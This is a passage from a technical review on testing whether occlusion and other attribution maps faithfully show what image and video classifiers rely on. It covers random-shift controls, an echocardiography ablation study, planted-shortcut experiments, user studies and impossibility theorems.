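A deletion or insertion test should use at least one fill that was not used to make the map. With three fills, there are nine combinations of map fill and test fill, and researchers should report the six in which the two differ. If a method outperforms others only when the fills match, its advantage probably comes from the fill.

Every map's score also needs to be compared with that of a random map. Independent random pixels are a poor control because deleting scattered pixels lowers the classifier's score quickly for reasons unrelated to the evidence. A fairer control is a copy of the real map shifted by a random distance in space and time, with anything that passes one edge wrapping around to the opposite one. The copy keeps the size and smoothness of the highlighted areas but puts them in the wrong place. If the real map is no better than its shifted copies, it has only a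 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19 in a set of 19. Shifted copies often highlight the edges of the picture, so the comparison should also include a map that highlights the centre.

Finally, Tomsett and colleagues found that scores varied widely between images, although the averages over 10,000 images looked very precise. They point out that earlier studies had reported only the averages, which hide this variation. When comparing two methods, it helps to compute the difference in score on each clip and report the range of the middle half of these differences, along with the share of clips on which each method scored better. If one method leads by 0.02 on average but scores better on only 55 of 100 clips, someone who has to explain a single decision has little reason to prefer its map.

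## Does the map show what the classifier relies on?

Suppose a grey mask over the pool lowers the probability of "Diving" from 0.9 to 0.3. People could draw three conclusions from this, each needing more evidence than the last.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | Hiding the pool with grey pixels lowered the probability by 0.6 | Two runs, one with the mask and one without |
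| Reliance on a region | The network relies on the area that contains the pool | Other fills, control regions, and masks that also cover any copies of the evidence |
| Reliance on a feature | The network recognises diving by the ripples in the water | Clips in which the ripples change and everything else stays the same |

An occlusion map shows how much the classifier's score changes when each region is covered. It is weaker evidence that the classifier relies on those regions, because part of a drop may come from the fill used to cover the region, and a region with no drop may still matter if the same evidence appears elsewhere in the video.

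The map provides almost no evidence about the feature, because a mask removes the water's colour, ripples and movement together.

### A test on heart ultrasound

*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether attribution maps show which region a network relies on. Its two networks estimate the ejection fraction from an ultrasound video of the heart. The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the left ventricle that the heart pumps out with each beat. Hiding a region therefore changes a numerical estimate instead of a class score.

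The two networks were R(2+1)D and a transformer, VideoMAE, and both received 32 frames of 112 by 112 pixels. Han and Kim made the maps with Grad-CAM for R(2+1)D and with a method that combines attention weights and gradients for VideoMAE. They used occlusion as the reference test for these maps, so the study doesn't show how accurate an occlusion map would have been.

Researchers usually judge such a map by how much it overlaps with the ventricle, which experts have outlined in two frames of each video. Han and Kim divided the picture into 7 by 7 cells, kept the 30 percent with the highest values, and measured the share of those cells that lay in the ventricle. They also put random maps through the same steps to measure the overlap expected by chance, which was 0.164 for adults. The overlap was 4.20 times chance for R(2+1)D and 3.55 times chance for VideoMAE, a difference of only 18 percent.

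They then tested whether the networks needed the ventricle:

1. Fill the ventricle's cells in all 32 frames with pixels drawn at random from the rest of the ultrasound image. Han and Kim avoided black because it could have affected the estimate by itself.
2. Fill the same number of cells elsewhere, outside both the ventricle and the area the map highlights. This is the control.
3. Subtract the control's effect on the estimated ejection fraction, EF:

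   u = |EF(ventricle hidden) − EF(unchanged)| − |EF(control hidden) − EF(unchanged)|

4. Do the same for the cells that the map highlights outside the ventricle, in case the network relies on something there.

The table includes a second set of videos, from children.

| Measure | R(2+1)D, adults | VideoMAE, adults | R(2+1)D, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the ventricle, relative to chance | 4.20 | 3.55 | 4.71 |
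| Effect of hiding the ventricle, relative to the control | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Videos where neither the ventricle nor the highlighted area mattered | 13% | 62% | 17% |
| Overlap in those videos, relative to chance | 2.42 | 3.39 | 2.42 |
| How well overlap identifies the videos where the ventricle matters (0.5 is chance) | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Hiding the ventricle moved R(2+1)D's estimate six times as much as hiding the control region, but VideoMAE's only twice as much. The overlap scores ranked the networks in the same order but gave little indication of how much they differed. For VideoMAE, the overlap was almost as high in the videos where hiding the ventricle made no difference as in all videos together. A map that closely matched the ventricle in a single video was therefore no evidence that VideoMAE had used it.

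The fourth step tests whether the maps could have been right and the experts' outline too narrow. VideoMAE needed the highlighted area but not the ventricle in only 3.3 percent of its videos, and R(2+1)D did in only 4.8 percent of its videos.

Because the fill is random, Han and Kim also checked that the results were repeatable. They measured every video in two independent batches, A and B, of three random fills each, and computed the reliability

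λ = Cov(A, B) / Var((A + B)/2)

This is 1 if the differences between videos are the same in both batches and 0 if they are only noise. It ranged from 0.90 to 0.98.

VideoMAE's lower ratio may partly reflect a stronger reaction to the fill, so the ratios of 6 and 2 still don't mean that R(2+1)D depends on the ventricle three times as much. Suppose hiding the ventricle moves one network's estimate by 6 points and the control moves it by 1, while the figures for another network are 8 and 3. Hiding the ventricle adds 5 points beyond the control in both cases, but the ratios are 6.0 and 2.7.

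Occluding a region may also fail to remove the information it provides. Han and Kim point out that a network could get equivalent information from the heart muscle around the ventricle, and the test would then indicate that the network doesn't use the ventricle. The filled cells still mark where the ventricle was, so a network that needed only the ventricle's position might perform almost as well.

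### Two frames or all 32?

The ejection fraction depends on how full the ventricle is at its largest and at its smallest, and the experts outlined it in these two frames. When Han and Kim hid the ventricle only in these frames, the estimate moved by 0.0173 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0182 for the control, a ratio of 0.95. In 95 percent of the videos, neither the ventricle nor the highlighted area mattered. When they hid the same regions in all 32 frames, that share fell to 62 percent. The scale and the 62 percent match VideoMAE, so this finding appears to concern the transformer and not the convolutional network.

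A researcher who ran only the two-frame version would have concluded that the network does not use the ventricle. But that version tests only whether the network needs the ventricle in those two frames while the other 30 still show it, whereas hiding it in all 32 tests whether the network needs it at all. Neighbouring frames contain overlapping evidence, as Wijayasingha also notes, so the network can presumably make up for the loss of two. The remaining effect was mostly a response to the fill, which would explain why the control had the same effect.

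The two frames that doctors use to calculate ejection fraction may not matter more to a network than other frames. In VideoMAE's maps, they had 0.985 times the weight they would have if all frames were weighted equally. The maps could be wrong about timing, but here they agree with the occlusion test. Han and Kim recommend always stating how many frames the mask covered.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

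Nobody knew in advance what the two heart networks relied on. Researchers can create a known answer by planting a shortcut. For example, they can paste a small square onto some training pictures and label them all "tench", a fish. Once a network has learned to classify anything with the square as a tench, a correct map of such a picture must highlight the square.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted shortcuts of this kind in 36 image networks and tested seven methods, including occlusion sensitivity. They drew a box around the area each map highlighted and restored the original pixels inside it. If the network then returned to the correct class, the box had covered enough of the square. This test needs no artificial fill, because the original picture is available. The table shows the results for VGG16 with a grey square. Overlap is the area shared by the box and the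 square, divided by the total area they cover.

| Width and place of the square | Occlusion, overlap | Occlusion, pictures restored | LIME, pictures restored | Grad-CAM, pictures restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels, corner | 0.44 | 65% | 98% | 63% |
| 40 pixels, corner | 0.39 | 34% | 75% | 13% |
| 60 pixels, corner | 0.54 | 45% | 60% | 24% |
| 20 pixels, random | 0.37 | 68% | 93% | 51% |
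| 40 pixels, random | 0.27 | 45% | 89% | 58% |
| 60 pixels, random | 0.10 | 9% | 68% | 22% |

Occlusion did worst on large squares in random places. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the fixed steps of the sliding patch, which may not line up with the square. But a square 60 pixels wide would probably span several patch positions wherever it lies, so alignment is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A network that has learned to find the square anywhere may also recognise it from whatever part is still visible, in which case hiding one part at a time changes little. LIME, which hides many regions together, did much better. Occlusion did better on small triggers that differed in colour, shape or texture, and restored every picture for 6 of 18 networks. Lin and colleagues used the default settings throughout, so a larger patch might have helped.

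A network may not learn a shortcut that was planted in its training data. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) paired sounds with particular backgrounds in the training recordings, then compared the networks' performance with and without these backgrounds. The networks had apparently learned to use the background for four pairs, such as birds with wind, but not for dogs with a clock, so a map that gave the clock a low value would have been correct.

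Reliance can also be partial. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in training pictures at four different frequencies and then added it to test pictures of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the network misclassified more of these ships as dogs, and more of the map's highest values fell inside the patch. (These maps come from a method that traces errors back to training pictures, not from occlusion.)

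### False alarms and unknown shortcuts

A useful map must highlight a shortcut the network uses and give a low value to one it ignores. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested both in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They took datasets of X-rays and dog photographs and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class in each. To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to pictures from other classes. They called the network faulty if it switched its prediction to the class with the planted shortcut for more than 85 percent of these pictures, and normal if it did so for fewer than 10 percent.

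They tested four gradient methods and compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. On the dog photographs, maps of the faulty networks scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the method. Maps of the normal networks, which did not use the tag, scored between 0.73 and 0.81. Someone looking at these maps could easily conclude that a normal network used the tag.

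Adebayo and colleagues didn't test occlusion, which should have some protection against this error. If a network ignores a tag, hiding the tag changes the score only through the effect of the fill, which a control region can reveal. But occlusion has no protection against a shortcut the user doesn't know about. If the clips being examined don't contain the tag, the mask can't hide it, and the maps may look normal. Blur caused problems for all four gradient methods. An occlusion map might correctly mark a blurred background as important, but it could not show that the blur was the reason.

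Averaging maps over many pictures can help reveal a shortcut that always appears in the same place. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) trained a detector on pictures with a yellow circle at the top right corner of every stop sign. It made maps by hiding random regions, and the average map for stop signs had a visible spot in that corner. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) adds a statistical test that divides medical images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and compares the rankings of three models over the whole dataset.

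Maps have also revealed a shortcut that nobody planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark that had gone unnoticed in a widely used photo collection. A neural network trained on ImageNet didn't rely on the watermark.

These tests used still images or sound. A video version could add a logo only to frames 5 to 8 of "Diving" clips, then check whether the network labels other clips "Diving" when they contain the logo. Researchers would know where and when the map should highlight the logo, so the test could show whether a method finds the right location but the wrong frames.

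### Do maps help people find a fault?

A correct map is of little use if people can't learn from it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* with 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with a network's predictions, and most also saw attribution maps. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures, without maps. One group received maps unrelated to the network, to check whether just having a map made people pay more attention.

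In the first task, the network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second task used two families of leaves that are hard to tell apart by shape, and the third used red foxes and kit foxes, which the network often confused. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last round.

| What people saw while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
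|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated maps | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Occlusion maps | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM maps | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |

Occlusion maps clearly helped people discover that the network used the background. For the leaves, their advantage across all three rounds was too small to be statistically significant, and none of the methods helped with the foxes. Methods with better deletion scores were not more useful to people, so a map that does well on a standard test of faithfulness may still help people learn little.

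The results were less encouraging when people had to judge whether a network was safe to use. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of the classifiers relied on a planted shortcut, and only some participants received a warning that this was possible. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3, whether or not they had received the warning. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used a method that measures how much a network depends on concepts the user names.

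The two studies are consistent, because learning to predict a network from a series of examples is different from deciding whether to approve it, and because snow fills much of a picture. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), which placed birds on skies and dogs in bamboo forests, also suggests that people may not make reliable decisions even when a method reveals a planted background.

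*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of such experiments, concludes that maps are valuable for detecting bias but can lead people to misjudge which features matter. It finds no convincing evidence that they help with simple image classification. Other aids may work better for that task. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), people judged whether a network's label for an ImageNet picture was correct. Those who saw three similar training pictures did better than those who saw attribution maps.

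### From the place to the reason

Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps helped with huskies but not with foxes because maps show people where to look but not what to look for. If the maps highlight snow behind a wolf and grass behind a husky, people can easily guess the rule. But if they highlight the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know whether the network uses the ears' length, shape or colour. Maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which fits this explanation, though it is only a correlation across three tasks.

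*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) shows gradient maps for a classifier of pointy noses and a classifier of big noses. Both maps highlight the same part of the face, even though the classifiers respond to different features and tend to respond in opposite directions. An occlusion mask over the nose would probably also fail to show this difference, because it hides size and shape together.

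Showing that a network relies on a feature requires changing that feature while leaving the rest of the region alone. *Disentangling Where and When* proposes a crude version of this for its "wash" clips, a still-image test that removes all the motion.

In video, a generative model can make such changes without stopping the motion. In *Back to the Feature*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2025) start from the first frame of a clip and use an image-to-video model to generate the rest. They adjust the model's random starting noise until the classifier predicts a different class they have chosen. Comparing the original clip with the generated one can then suggest which movement changed the prediction.

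They tested the method on transformers, including one trained on artificial videos of a single object moving up, down, left or right. No single frame reveals the class, so the classifier can only use the direction of motion. The method changed a clip of an object moving down into clips of it moving left, up and right, as it should. Real actions are harder to interpret. If "hand waving" becomes "taking a selfie", the generator may have changed both the arm's position and its movement. A new clip shows a change that was enough to alter the prediction, but it doesn't prove that the classifier used the same feature in the original.

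Another approach is to follow the evidence through the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, mainly used composite photographs, such as birds pasted onto land or water, so they could change the background and leave the bird intact. They ran an image classifier on both versions. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the internal values at the background's location with those from the changed version, and measured how much of the background's effect disappeared:

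W = (logit for the original − logit after replacing the values in this layer) / (logit for the original − logit for the changed picture)

Suppose changing the background lowers the logit from 8 to 4. If replacing the values in an early layer lowers it to 5, then W is 0.75. If the same replacement in a late layer lowers it only to 7.8, W is 0.05. Wang and Lu found this general pattern, in which the effect of a cue first spreads to other locations in the network, and after a certain layer, replacing the values at the cue's original location no longer removes the effect.

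This requires access to the network's inner layers, so it isn't a black-box test. It shows how information from a region travels, but not which property of the region matters. It also suggests caution with methods like Grad-CAM, which use late layers, where high values in one place may contain evidence from another. Occlusion avoids this problem because it changes the input itself.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

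Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some kinds of map can't reliably answer a basic question: how does the output respond to small changes in a feature, such as the brightness of one pixel? The main theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its values φ_j for all the features add up to

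Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − (average of f over the reference inputs)

The reference inputs could be a single black picture or the training data. A method is linear if, whenever the network's output is a sum of one function per feature, the value the method gives each feature depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

In the simplest example, the only feature is brightness, which is 1 in the input and 0 in the reference. Two networks both output 0.9 at brightness 1 and 0.1 at brightness 0. Near 1, the first network's output rises with brightness, while the second's has already peaked and is falling. Any complete method gives the feature a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in both networks, so a user can't tell from the value whether more brightness would raise or lower the output.

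The theorem generalises this to a user who must choose between any two such behaviours. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when it is absent, each for the least favourable network. For any rule based only on the map,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in the worst case the map is no better than guessing. The theorem assumes that the possible networks include fairly simple piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

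The theorem is a worst-case result, so the maps could still work on some trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested ten networks for each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all of these experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, were also close to guessing on the three image datasets. The experiments changed one pixel at a time by up to 10 percent of its range, so they tested something much finer than whether a network relies on the swimming pool.

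Single-region occlusion is linear in this sense but not complete, as the toy goldfinch and violin classifiers showed, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

Occlusion only partly escapes this problem. In the example with two networks, replacing the brightness of 1 with a fill of 0 lowers the score by 0.8 in both, so occlusion can't distinguish them either. But occlusion measures something different, which is the effect of replacing the original pixel with black. That effect is exactly a drop of 0.8 in both networks, and it is misleading only as evidence about smaller changes.

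*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one value per feature can't represent even some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, but that values for groups of features can. The toy violin classifier illustrates the idea because it needs the violin and the bow together, which is a property of the pair rather than of either cue.

### The case for direct measurement

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network on changed inputs to find out. The best argument for occlusion is that it also runs the network on changed inputs.

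They give a guarantee for one such question: does the output change by more than ε when a feature changes by up to δ? Suppose the output never changes by more than L for each unit of change in the feature. With n random changes, a user can detect a real effect with a probability of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

and will never report one that doesn't exist. For example, with L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a probability of 92 percent. But the cost grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a probability above 90 percent. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels in one frame has 768 colour values, so nobody can test everything it might have contained.

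Occlusion is practical because it measures only the effect of one particular fill, or the average effect of a few random fills. Han and Kim needed only six random fills per video for reliable results, because they asked whether hiding the ventricle matters more than hiding an equal area elsewhere. They argue that such a test has an advantage over deletion and insertion, which use the map's own ranking to decide what to remove. Experts outlined the ventricle, so the map being judged did not influence which region was hidden.

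A full occlusion map is less focused because it shows hundreds of measurements and highlights the largest. If a scan has 507 mask positions and the effect of the fill varies randomly between them, the largest measured drop will usually overstate the effect at that position, since positions with a large random part are more likely to come out on top. Measuring the same region again with new fills corrects this for one clip. To support a claim about how the network recognises diving in general, the user would have to name the region first, such as the water, and then hide it in clips that were not used in the search.
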